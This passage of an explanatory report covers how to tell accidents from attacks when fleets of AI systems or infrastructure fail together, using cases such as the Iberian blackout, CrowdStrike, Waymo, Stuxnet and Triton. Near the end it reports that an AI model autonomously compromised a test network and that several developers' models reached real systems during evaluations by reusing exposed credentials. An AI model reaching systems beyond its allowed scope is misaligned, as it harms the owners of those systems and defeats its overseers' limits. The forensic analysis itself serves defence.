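The first generators disconnected at 12:32. As the voltage rose, more generators disconnected, and the voltage kept rising. According to Digital Substation, the whole collapse took about 90 seconds, during which Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal lost 5,900. ENTSO-E says this was the first time a cascade of rising voltage and disconnections had led to a blackout on the continental European grid. The final report attributes the blackout to several interacting weaknesses, including poor voltage control.

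Accurate clocks were essential because the collapse was so fast. A 40-second error would have moved an event across nearly half the sequence, whereas in Ohio the first line failures were many minutes apart.

Important data were also missing. S&P Global reported that measuring equipment at the Spanish grid operator had lost power, which delayed the full figures. When the factual report appeared, Insurance Journal noted gaps in the data and unexplained losses of generation. The panel wrote to the Spanish government and the grid operator to request data. According to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*, the factual report drew on more than 300 gigabytes of data.

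Companies that didn't run the grid held some of the evidence. Manufacturers of solar equipment supplied data showing that many inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, had switched off because of high voltage. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* explains that small installations could experience excessive voltage while the main transmission lines stayed within their limits. Investigators of an AI failure may likewise need records from chip makers, cloud companies or mobile networks.

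The Spanish government's inquiry investigated a possible cyberattack and reported in June 2025 that it had found no evidence of one. Sanchez Molina, in *Shedding light on the Iberian blackout*, found that the panel's factual report fundamentally agreed with the government's account. But the panel's task was technical, and ENTSO-E's summary doesn't discuss a cyberattack, so the agreement supports the explanation of how the grid collapsed much more than it supports the finding that there was no evidence of a cyberattack.

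A detailed timeline allows one useful test. A generator that disconnected to protect itself should have records of excessive voltage just beforehand, whereas one responding to a false command could have disconnected while the voltage was normal. A power plant with no usable records can't be tested this way, so unexplained losses early in a sequence deserve particular attention.

### What the pattern of failures suggests

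Both blackouts spread through physical connections. Failures in a fleet of AI systems could spread the same way, but they could also happen all at once, follow the schedule of an update, or occur at a time fixed in advance. Each pattern makes some explanations more likely, but no pattern can establish intent.

If the whole fleet stops within a minute, the units probably lost something they all depended on or received the same command. Any of the four explanations could account for this, as they could for the suspected loss of the cloud link in Wuhan.

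The exact spacing of the stops can still narrow the possibilities. Suppose each car contacts the server every 30 seconds and stops after two missed contacts. If the server fails, the cars will stop between 30 and 60 seconds later, spread fairly evenly. A stop command sent to every car would probably halt them within a second or two. In the Wuhan case, the public knows when calls to the police began but not when each car stopped, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

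When each failure puts more strain on its neighbours, a small accident can grow into a large one. In an AI service, for example, traffic from a failed server might move to the next server and overload that one too. Failures that spread along links in this way are evidence for a design flaw or a natural trigger acting on an overloaded system.

An attacker can start the same chain by disabling the first few units, much as intruders in Ukraine opened circuit breakers remotely. A worm also spreads from machine to machine, but it follows communication links rather than shared workload. Investigators can therefore compare the order of failures with maps of both. If the failures spread between machines that exchange messages but share no workload, a worm or a malicious instruction passed between AI agents becomes more likely.

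**Spread along an update schedule.** Operators often install an update on a small part of a fleet before the rest. If units fail in the order they were updated, each after a similar interval, investigators have good reason to suspect the update. An accidental defect is usually the most likely explanation, but an intruder or a saboteur on the staff who tampered with the update before its release would produce the same timing.

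An attacker might also strike just after a legitimate update so that people blame the update. The failures would then probably begin together, regardless of when each unit installed the update. But the lack of a recent update doesn't rule out a defect. FirstEnergy had last made major changes to its control software in 1998, five years before the race condition appeared.

**Failure at a preset time.** A failure at exactly midnight or on the hour may come from a logic bomb, which is malicious code set to run at a chosen time, but it may just as well come from a scheduled backup or an expired licence or security certificate. Investigators should look for ordinary scheduled jobs first, then run an isolated copy of the system with its clock moved forward to see whether the failure recurs.

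The uncorrected times are useful too. Suppose three cars each contain code that stops them when their own clock reaches 02:00:00. One clock is three seconds fast, one is accurate and one is two seconds slow. The uncorrected times will all be 02:00:00, but the corrected times will be 01:59:57, 02:00:00 and 02:00:02. If a server had stopped all three cars at the same instant, the corrected times would match and the uncorrected ones would differ. Comparing the two sets of times can therefore show that each car followed its own clock. Investigators then have to find out who put the instruction there and why.

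## Finding what the failed systems had in common

A timeline shows the order in which units failed. To find out why those units failed while others kept running, investigators compare the two groups. Anything that most of the failed units had and most of the others lacked, such as a software version or a particular server, may be the shared cause or be closely related to it.

### Ruling out coincidence

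Machines break down all the time, and a few will break down together by chance. So investigators should first check whether the failures have a shared cause.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 driverless vehicles and estimates from its records that each has a 0.001 probability of failing in any given hour. If the vehicles fail independently, so that one failure doesn't make another more likely, the operator should expect 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 failure an hour. The actual number will vary. With n vehicles and a failure probability of p, the probability of exactly k failures is C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k vehicles out of n.

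By this formula, five or more vehicles will fail in the same hour about once every 270 hours, or 11 days. Ten or more will fail in the same hour about once in a thousand years. The probability of 100 or more failures in an hour is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶¹, so this effectively never happens by chance.

The least certain number in this calculation is the failure rate of 0.001. Vehicles may fail more often in heavy rain or at rush hour, so the rate should come from comparable hours. But an error in the rate would not make coincidence a plausible explanation for 100 failures. If the true rate were ten times higher, the probability would still be below 10⁻⁶⁰. If rain had made every vehicle a hundred times more likely to fail, the rain would be the shared cause.

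Smaller clusters can be coincidence. In a fleet of this size, five cars would stall within the same hour two or three times a month, though it may look like an attack to the people stuck behind them.

### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers needed to estimate how often shared causes would defeat backup equipment. In the mid-1970s Karl Fleming, an engineer at the American company General Atomic, proposed what became known as the beta-factor model. It splits a component's failure rate, λ, into an independent part and a shared part:

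λ = λ(independent) + λ(shared), and β = λ(shared) / λ

Beta is therefore the fraction of a component's failures that come from shared causes.

Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, each with a probability of 0.01 of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flooded room or a maintenance crew making the same mistake on each pump, then β is 0.1. The shared part of each pump's failure probability is 0.001 and the independent part is 0.009, so the probability of losing both pumps is about 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108. That is nearly 11 times the earlier figure, even though each pump is as reliable as before.

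The effect on a large fleet is more extreme. If β is 0.05 for the 1,000 vehicles, independent failures average 0.95 an hour and shared failures average 0.05, so the total is still one an hour. But the shared failures happen at the same time, so the whole fleet stops about once every 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years. An operator that tracks only its average failure rate won't notice this risk.

The basic model assumes that a shared event disables every unit, but in many mass failures some units keep running. Later models give each unit a probability of surviving the event. Engineers also estimate beta from past failures, which are scarce for new AI systems and are a poor guide to attackers, who choose when to act. The model is useful for planning, and it explains why a mass failure is much less surprising than it would be if units failed independently, but it can't identify the cause of a particular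 failure.

### Comparing failed and unaffected units

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 vehicles have stopped. Some vehicles run a new build (version) of the driving software and others run an old one. The vehicles connect to two cloud regions, which are separate groups of data centres. The investigators count the failures by build and region.

| Group | Vehicles | Failures | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
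| New software build | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Old software build | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Cloud region A | 110 | 99 | 90% |
| Cloud region B | 890 | 1 | 0.11% |

Of the stopped vehicles, 60% ran the old build, the same share as in the whole fleet. Vehicles therefore failed at the same rate on either build, so the build doesn't explain why some stopped and others didn't. Someone who looked only at the stopped vehicles might blame the old build because most of them ran it.

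The cloud region almost entirely explains which vehicles failed. Dividing 90% by 0.11% gives a risk ratio of about 800, meaning that vehicles connected to region A were about 800 times as likely to fail as those connected to region B. The exact figure is uncertain because it depends on a single failure in region B. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 110 to 5,700, and even the low end is far too large to attribute to chance.

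The lone failure in region B is probably an ordinary breakdown, since 890 vehicles with an hourly failure probability of 0.001 should produce about 0.9 failures an hour. The 11 vehicles in region A that kept running are more useful for finding the cause. If they all had an older settings file, for example, the fault may lie in the newer one. If they were parked with their computers off, they were never exposed to the fault, and the investigators should leave them out of the count.

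The new build could have appeared to cause the failures if the operator had installed it on a larger share of vehicles in region A than elsewhere. Suppose 88 of region A's 110 vehicles had the new build and 79 of them failed, along with 20 of the 22 on the old build. The one failure in region B was on the old build. Across the fleet, 79 of 400 vehicles on the new build failed (20%), against 21 of 600 on the old one (3.5%). Comparing the builds within each region would reveal the mistake, because about 90% of region A's vehicles failed on either build.

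If every vehicle in region A had the new build and no vehicle in region B did, counting failures could not show whether the build or region A's servers caused them. The investigators would have to run an experiment, such as connecting an isolated vehicle with the old build to a copy of region A's servers.

Investigators also need to be careful about how many characteristics they compare. If they test 50 irrelevant ones and flag any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, they will flag two or three on average. This hardly matters with a risk ratio of 800, but it matters a lot when only six units have failed.

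The comparison shows that the fault reached the vehicles through region A, but not whether someone caused it deliberately, because an attacker who wanted to stop many vehicles at once would choose the same point.

The 2008 power cut in Florida, which blacked out about half the state for eight hours, is an example of this ambiguity. It began with an engineer's actions in a substation. Control Global's *Malfunction or cyber attack* (2019), by the control-system engineer Joe Weiss, points out that only the engineer's motive separated an accident from an attack. Weiss concludes that malice doesn't matter as long as investigators find the malfunction and can prevent it from recurring. That is reasonable for a weakness in the equipment, but a person who meant to cause the failure can look for another weakness.

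### What AI systems share

The same method works for AI systems in general, provided that investigators know what to compare. The table gives five common dependencies.

| Shared dependency | Units likely to fail together | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, which several companies may adapt for their own products | Products from different companies, on similar inputs | Similar products built on another model |
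| Update channel | Units that received the same release | Units still waiting for it |
| Cloud service | Units connected to the same servers, whatever software they run | Units on another region or provider |
| Data feed, such as maps or prices | Units that read the same bad entry | Units using an older copy or another supplier |
| Safety rule | Units that meet the same situation | Units with a different rule, or that never met the situation |

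Some shared components are hard to see from outside. Two banks may buy assistants from different suppliers without realising that both suppliers use the same base model. If both assistants fail on the same afternoon, each bank will naturally look for a fault in its own system.

A shared safety rule is easy to overlook because a rule that causes trouble only when a whole fleet follows it will pass a test on one car.

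AI fleets can also be too uniform for a comparison. If every unit has the same model, update, servers, data and rules, and every unit fails, there is no unaffected group. Investigators then have to compare the failed units with other operators' systems, the same fleet on an earlier day, or copies in a laboratory. In Wuhan, a list of which cars stopped and which kept running would be a good start, but nobody has published one.

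### Natural triggers and design flaws

Once investigators know what the failed units shared, they can ask whether a natural event or a design flaw caused the failure. They can consider whether a unit with a different design would have survived the same conditions. Often it would have, in which case both the natural event and the flaw help explain the failure.

Some mass failures have no natural trigger. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, less than 1% of the total, but the crashes still grounded flights and disrupted banks and hospitals.

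Comparing the machines that crashed with those that didn't pointed to one file, which CrowdStrike released at 04:09 UTC and withdrew 78 minutes later. The machines at risk ran Windows, had version 7.11 or later of CrowdStrike's software, and were online during those 78 minutes. Windows machines without the software didn't crash, which made a fault in Windows alone less likely. Macs and Linux machines with the software were unaffected, as were Windows machines that were off at the time.

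CrowdStrike's engineers then found that the file made the software look for a 21st input when it had received only 20, so the software read memory it shouldn't have and crashed the whole machine. Earlier files hadn't used the 21st input, and an error in CrowdStrike's checking software let the new file through. The comparison alone couldn't have ruled out sabotage, but the checking error explained how CrowdStrike could have released the file by accident.

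**The A320 recall.** A natural trigger probably exposed a flaw in an update to the Airbus A320. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes records from the US National Transportation Safety Board.

Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator fitted with real aircraft parts. *Single Event Upset*, by the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, reports that the tests ruled out every scenario except a high-energy particle flipping a bit, a single 0 or 1, in a flight-control computer. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) warned that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt flight-control data. The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft.

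The European directive sorted aircraft by whether they had software version L104, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. Airlines had to replace or modify the computers in aircraft with L104 before the next passenger flight, returning them to the previous version, L103+. By 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft were still grounded.

Particles strike aircraft running any software version, so if L104 made the difference, the software was at fault as well as the particle. EASA (2026), the European regulator, describes the problem as a susceptibility "introduced by a software update". Airliners normally tolerate flipped bits. For example, three channels may do the same calculation and the system takes the majority answer, so one corrupted channel doesn't change the result. Daniels (2026), an avionics software engineer, suspects in *Are software upsets really a cosmic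 mystery?* that L104 added a function the other channels didn't check. He calls this a guess, and the American investigation was still open when he wrote in May 2026.

One incident is far too few for a comparison like the one between regions A and B, so the case against L104 depends on the simulator tests and on how the software works. Similar symptoms wouldn't be enough to show a shared cause. In 2008 a Qantas A330 pitched down and more than 100 people were injured, but Australian investigators thought a particle strike extremely unlikely. They blamed faulty sensor data and a flaw in how the flight computers handled it.

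There is also some doubt about the Sun's role in the JetBlue incident. SIDC found no burst of solar protons on 30 October and considers a cosmic ray more likely. A single cosmic ray would strike one aircraft, whereas a solar storm exposes many at once. A storm on 11 November raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level. If a storm like that had upset several A320s, it would have been a natural common cause, because the aircraft would have shared the trigger as well as the flaw. In the JetBlue incident, they shared only the flaw.

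When Waymo's cars stalled in San Francisco during a power cut on 20 December 2025, it wasn't clear how the power cut had stopped them. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* offered several possibilities before the company explained the failure. The power cut might have taken down the wireless network, leaving the cars unable to reach remote staff. The staff might have been in contact with the cars but unable to suggest anything the cars would accept. Or requests for help might have arrived faster than the company could handle them.

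Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) supports the last of these. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo had adopted this rule early on, and the power cut produced so many requests that a backlog formed.

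This kind of backlog can grow quickly. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 come in. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. Each waiting car can also block others.

The timing fits. Waymo (2026) told California regulators that some signals were dark by noon but that its cars had no notable difficulty for the first few hours. At about 5 pm requests rose well above their usual level, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended the service. The cars and the rule were the same all afternoon, so dark signals alone can't explain the stalls. Waymo's filing doesn't explain why requests surged at five. (The sun had set a few minutes earlier, which may or may not be relevant.)

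Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the area without power and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the rule. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, so people had to move a car after fewer than 64. City officials gave a consistent figure of more than 60 at a hearing, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

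Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars quoted by Fortune (2025), blamed an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This seems right, because each car followed its rule. The flaw was applying that rule to a whole fleet without enough staff to answer the cars' requests. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell cars that they are in a blackout, so they make fewer requests.

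Sometimes a fleet stops because somebody ordered it to. In November 2026 Waymo withdrew its driverless cars from freeways across the United States. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California had barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November because they kept entering construction zones, and that Waymo then suspended freeway rides elsewhere too. Without that public explanation, the withdrawal might have looked like a mass breakdown.

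Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes a recall of 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet, after 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. The cause seems to be a design flaw, but it could show only when a car met a closed lane, so the failures came a few at a time over nearly six weeks. Investigators who look only for simultaneous failures can miss a shared flaw like this one.

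Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents, then recalled 3,871 cars and resumed the rides in late July (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The problem came back, which suggests that the earlier repair had missed part of the cause. At the end of November, the company was still working on a permanent fix.

### Several faults at once

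Comparing failed systems is harder when more than one thing has gone wrong. In August and September 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, complained that its answers had got worse. Some suspected that the company was deliberately weakening the model to save computing power. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic instead attributed the problem to three bugs whose effects overlapped.

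On 5 August a routing error began sending some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work between servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. If one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none.

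On 25 August a mistaken setting on one type of server began to corrupt Claude's text. A user who asked a question in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. At about the same time, new code exposed an old bug in how Claude chose its next word. Engineers had removed a workaround that hid the bug, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug was hard to study because it could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were running.

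Anthropic says each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and that together they looked like random degradation. Its staff didn't at first connect the surge in complaints on 29 August with that day's routine change.

Pooling all the failures can hide every cause. Suppose three types of server each have a different bug that spoils 10% of their answers. A table of all bad answers would show a 10% failure rate for each type, and investigators might conclude that server type explains nothing, as with the software builds in the fleet of 1,000 vehicles. They would do better to sort the failures by symptom and compare servers for each symptom. If one bug inserted stray Thai characters, for instance, they would find those characters on only one type of server.

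Sorting by platform would have helped diagnose the routing error. Misrouting affected at most 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service, 0.18% through Amazon's cloud, and less than 0.0004% through Google's. A fault in the model itself would probably have affected customers on all three.

Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand, the time of day or the load on its servers. The dates support the denial, because the problems began or worsened after specific software changes and eased as engineers reversed or repaired them. If Anthropic had deliberately lowered quality to save computing power at busy times, the problems should have risen and fallen with demand. Saving computing power is also an unlikely explanation for foreign characters in the middle of an answer. But only Anthropic has the routing records, so its users can't repeat the comparison.

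Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, when users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained about its quality for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three unrelated product changes, each affecting different users at different times. The underlying models hadn't changed, and developers who connected their own software directly to them weren't affected. That narrowed the search to the software Anthropic had built around the models.

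## Looking for an outside attacker

Once investigators know which server or update the failed units shared, they can search it for signs of an intruder. They need positive evidence to conclude that an outsider attacked. Suspicious timing or the lack of another explanation isn't enough.

### Signs of intrusion

Most of the evidence falls into five kinds. Each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Example in a driverless fleet | Innocent explanation to check |
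|---|---|---|
| Access that no authorised person accounts for | Someone logs in to the fleet's server as an engineer who was asleep at the time | A colleague or a scheduled program used the account |
| Commands without an operator | Cars receive a stop order that no member of staff sent | A bug sent an old command again |
| Unknown code | The update server contains a program that neither the company nor its suppliers released | A contractor left a diagnostic tool behind |
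| Contact with known attacker infrastructure | A server connects to an address that hackers have used before | Ordinary websites use the same address |
| Preparation before the event | Somebody spends weeks exploring the network and trying passwords | The company had hired people to test its security |

To check access, investigators list every login to the affected system, match each one to a person, and ask that person about it. They also compare the commands the staff sent with those the server passed on and those the cars received. If the cars received an order that isn't in the server's log, it came from somewhere else or somebody altered the log. To find unknown code, they hash every file and compare the results with the hashes of the files that the company and its suppliers released.

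Preparation is often the most persuasive of the five, because accidents happen without it. Looking for it means searching records from months before the failure.

AI agents make it harder to treat a command without a human operator as a sign of an outside attacker. An agent may issue thousands of commands a day that no person approved individually, so such commands are normal. Investigators have to find the instruction that led the agent to issue the command.

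A flood of junk traffic may leave none of these signs on the operator's own machines, because the sender never has to break in. In that case, the best evidence is in the network company's records, which may show where the requests came from and whether they resembled requests from real cars.

Investigators who find an intruder still need evidence that the intruder caused the failure, such as code that ran just before the failure and could have produced it. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) reports that people investigating a shutdown at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that had been there for years and was unrelated to the shutdown.

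### Two attacks on Ukraine's grid

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in western Ukraine for one to six hours. They had broken into the office networks of three distribution companies months earlier, using emails with malicious attachments, and from there had reached the systems that control substations. That day, they switched off about 30 substations, wiped computers, cut the backup power at an operations centre and flooded a call centre with calls.

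At one company, operators watched a cursor move across the screen and open circuit breakers while nobody in the room was touching the mouse. The companies knew that day that someone had attacked them. Few investigators get such clear evidence that no operator gave the commands.

Outside confirmation took longer. An American security company named a Russian hacking group, Sandworm, on 7 January. The US government published its account on 25 February, about two months after the blackout. Its team had interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations but hadn't been able to examine the technical evidence independently. The team also left open what part BlackEnergy, malware found on the companies' networks, had played. So it could confirm the attack without knowing exactly how the intruders had carried out every step.

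The second attack came just before midnight on 17 December 2016, when a substation outside Kyiv lost power and the city lost about a fifth of its supply for a little over an hour. This time there was no moving cursor to reveal an intruder. The national grid operator confirmed a cyberattack about a month later. In June 2017 security companies published analyses of the malware, Industroyer, which contained commands for switching equipment in substations. The malware is strong evidence of an attack because it could have caused this particular failure and had no ordinary reason to be there.

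Investigators had established within a month that this was an attack, and within six months they knew how it worked, but explaining its purpose took nearly three years. Dragos, an American industrial security company, studied the substation's logs and published its conclusions in 2019. The intruders had first opened every circuit breaker, then wiped the station's computers an hour later, and finally tried to disable four of the relays that protect the equipment. Dragos concluded that they wanted the staff to restore power without that protection, which could have damaged equipment and injured people. The attempt to disable the relays failed because the intruders sent the data to the wrong address.

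### Attacks that looked like faults

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. It changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. In early 2010 international inspectors noticed that staff were replacing an unusual number of centrifuges, but centrifuges often break. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012 that the Iranians had at first blamed the losses on poor parts and workmanship.

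People outside the plant discovered the code. In June 2010 a small antivirus company in Belarus found it while examining computers in Iran that kept restarting. Researchers elsewhere analyzed the code, and by November the American security company Symantec had shown that it interfered only with certain motor drives running at very high speeds, which matched those of the centrifuges at Natanz. The main version had begun spreading in June 2009, so it took about a year to find the code and another five months to work out what it did.

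The false readings show why anyone investigating an AI failure needs at least one record from outside the affected system. For a driverless car, that could be the mobile network's record of when the car lost contact, or video from a roadside camera.

Triton, the malware in the Saudi case, attacked safety controllers, the computers that shut down a plant when conditions become dangerous. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), it accidentally tripped one controller at the Petro Rabigh refinery on 2 June 2017. Engineers decided that the cause was mechanical, and the plant restarted after a week. On 4 August six controllers tripped, and the plant stopped for another ten days. (Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) gives the date as 7 August.)

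Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the second shutdown, told a conference that the June inquiry had examined the machinery and engineering but not cybersecurity. Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, gave Dark Reading a different account of what went wrong. It said the customer had removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, and that disconnecting the power had cleared their memory. The laboratory could test only whether the parts worked, and they did. Schneider also said it hadn't been on site in June, but E&E News reported that Schneider specialists had run tests at the plant.

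If Schneider's account is right, nobody found a mechanical fault. The controller had stopped for no visible reason and then passed its tests, so the cause should have been treated as unknown. Blaming a malfunction gave the intruders two more months in the network.

The second shutdown was harder to dismiss because six controllers had tripped. Technicians checked the workstations connected to the faulty equipment and, according to CyberScoop, soon found an odd file called "trilog.exe". Gutmanis's team found other tools the intruders had carelessly left behind. There were also remote sessions from the office network into engineering workstations, suspicious traffic from the control network, and antivirus alerts about a program that steals passwords. The team hadn't ruled out an insider at first, but these findings pointed to someone outside.

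Idaho National Laboratory says the attack was fully understood in November, about 90 days after the second shutdown. It counts 41 signs that the staff could in principle have observed beforehand, and judges that they had a better chance of noticing 14 of them. It estimates that acting on those 14 could have reduced the time needed to understand the attack to less than ten days. That may be optimistic, because the laboratory compiled the list knowing that an attack had occurred. Some of the signs, such as remote sessions and antivirus alerts, also appear on networks that nobody has attacked.

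### False alarms

On 8 November 2011 a repairman investigating a failed pump at a small water district near Springfield, Illinois, found a login from a Russian internet address in the control system's logs. It dated from June and used the username of Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. On 10 November a state intelligence centre circulated a report blaming the failure on an intruder in Russia, who had supposedly switched the control system on and off until the pump burned out.

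Mimlitz had been on holiday in Russia when the water district phoned him for advice, and he logged in to look at some charts (Zetter, 2011, *Comedy of Errors Led to False 'Water-Pump Hack' Report*). Although his name was next to the Russian address in the log, nobody at the intelligence centre called him. He told the Associated Press (2011) that one phone call would have cleared the matter up.

ICS-CERT, then the US government's response team for industrial computer systems, went to the site with the FBI's help, interviewed staff and collected logs. ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) announced on 23 November, 13 days after the first report, that there was no evidence of an intrusion. The login belonged to an authorised user, and Mimlitz told Zetter that the logs contained no sign of anyone switching the control system on and off. ICS-CERT was still working out why the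 pump had failed, but it could reject the story because investigators could check its specific claims about a login and a series of commands.

The intelligence centre had also treated months of "glitches" in the remote access system as possible signs of the intruder. Mimlitz blamed an old computer and some badly made network changes. Once people suspect an attack, ordinary trouble can look like preparation for it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Illinois utility targeted by cybersaboteurs?* notes that people had become much more sensitive to such attacks since the discovery of Stuxnet.

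On 29 December 2016 the US government published internet addresses and other traces that it associated with Russian hackers, so that companies could search for them. The next day Burlington Electric, a local utility in Vermont, found a match on a laptop. The Washington Post reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the American power grid, then corrected the story because the laptop wasn't connected to the grid's control systems. By 2 January officials had traced the false alarm to someone checking Yahoo email, which had connected the laptop to a listed address that also received plenty of innocent traffic.

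Large companies should expect matches like this. If one in 10,000 of the addresses ordinary computers contact is on such a list, a company whose machines contact 50,000 different addresses a day will get about five matches a day without any intruder. A match is a reason to check what the machine sent and received, and whether it did anything else unusual.

### From the intrusion to the intruder

After confirming an attack, investigators still have to work out who was behind it. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan divide this work into three levels in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015). At the technical level, analysts establish how the intruders got in and what their code did. At the operational level, they combine these findings with other information to understand the operation as a whole, including its aims and the resources it needed. At the strategic level, senior officials judge who was responsible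 and why, and decide how to respond.

Suppose intruders stop a fleet of driverless taxis. The technical finding might be that they used a stolen password to send a stop command. The operational finding might be that they spent four months in the network, stole nothing and waited for the evening rush. This behavior makes ordinary theft less likely but could fit a rival company, an extortionist or a foreign state. Investigators may need bank records, informants or intercepted messages to tell which, and the operator is unlikely to have these.

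Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree, so investigators can be confident at one level and unsure at the next. In October 2018 the security company FireEye concluded that a research institute owned by the Russian government had very likely helped build tools used by the group behind Triton. CyberScoop pointed out that this conclusion covered the group's other tools, not Triton itself. In March 2022 the US government unsealed charges against an employee of the institute over the refinery attack, nearly five years after the first shutdown.

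An attacker can also plant a false flag, which is evidence that points at someone else. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Games' Wi-Fi, website and ticketing. Staff restored most services by the next morning. Researchers soon noticed similarities to the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian hackers. The most striking similarity was that a hidden record of the software tools used to build the malware exactly matched the record in a known North Korean program.

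In March the security company Kaspersky showed that this record was forged. It described older tools than the ones that had produced the program, so somebody must have copied it from the North Korean malware. The discovery took about a month and removed the best evidence against North Korea, but it didn't identify the forger. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over the Olympic attack and both attacks on Ukraine's grid. Russia has denied involvement.

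Olympic Destroyer shows why investigators should ask how easily someone could have faked each clue. Copying a fragment of another group's code would take far less effort than faking a consistent trail of emails, rented servers and earlier break-ins over several years.

### Skill as evidence

Investigators have often used an attack's sophistication to narrow down who was responsible. Stuxnet exploited several Windows flaws that had not yet been fixed, and its creators understood both industrial controllers and uranium centrifuges. Few groups in 2010 could have done all this, so analysts suspected a state well before Sanger reported that the United States and Israel had built it.

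AI has weakened this reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, described a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, the hardest the institute had built. Some of its earlier test networks contained a weakness planted for the models to find, but this one had no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 attempts without human help. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the median cost was about $168, and the institute observed the model doing original security research.

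The conditions made the task easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The network had automated security controls, but no staff were watching for or responding to intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the model had less to search but also fewer ways in. A setup error gave the model more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no login credentials, so it started roughly where an attacker with an initial foothold would. The result doesn't show that the model could get into a real company from outside or avoid detection there.

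Investigators used to reason that only a well-funded team could find a new route through a well-defended network. If a model can find one for $168, many more suspects could have done it, provided they had the model.

Not everyone has full access to the most capable models yet. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access, so a highly original attack in December 2026 may still narrow the list of suspects somewhat. That may soon change. In 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber skills, according to the AI Security Institute. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts the more recent gap at four months. The institute cautions that this gap doesn't predict whether open models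 will match the large advances since February 2026.

The attacks British officials are seeing look less sophisticated. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, carried out with widely available tools and cheap models. None exploited a new kind of weakness. But AI lets attackers work faster, more persistently and on a larger scale. Attacks on dozens of targets through the night used to suggest an organisation with a large staff, but may now come from one person.

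Other clues depend less on skill. If the attackers knew a detail that the company had never published, investigators can ask who could have learned it and when. Stuxnet's creators, for example, knew the speeds of particular machines at Natanz, which a talented stranger would have had trouble guessing. But this evidence has limits, because an AI agent that gets into a network can quickly read the company's internal documents.

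An AI system can also break in without anybody intending to attack the victim. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The victim of such an accident could find genuine evidence of unexplained logins, strange commands and weeks of apparent preparation. Because nobody intended an attack, the break-in is closer to a design flaw in somebody else's test than to an external attack in the usual sense. Investigators would be wise to contact AI developers and testing organisations early, just as the Illinois centre should have phoned Mimlitz.

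### When a malfunction and an attack look the same

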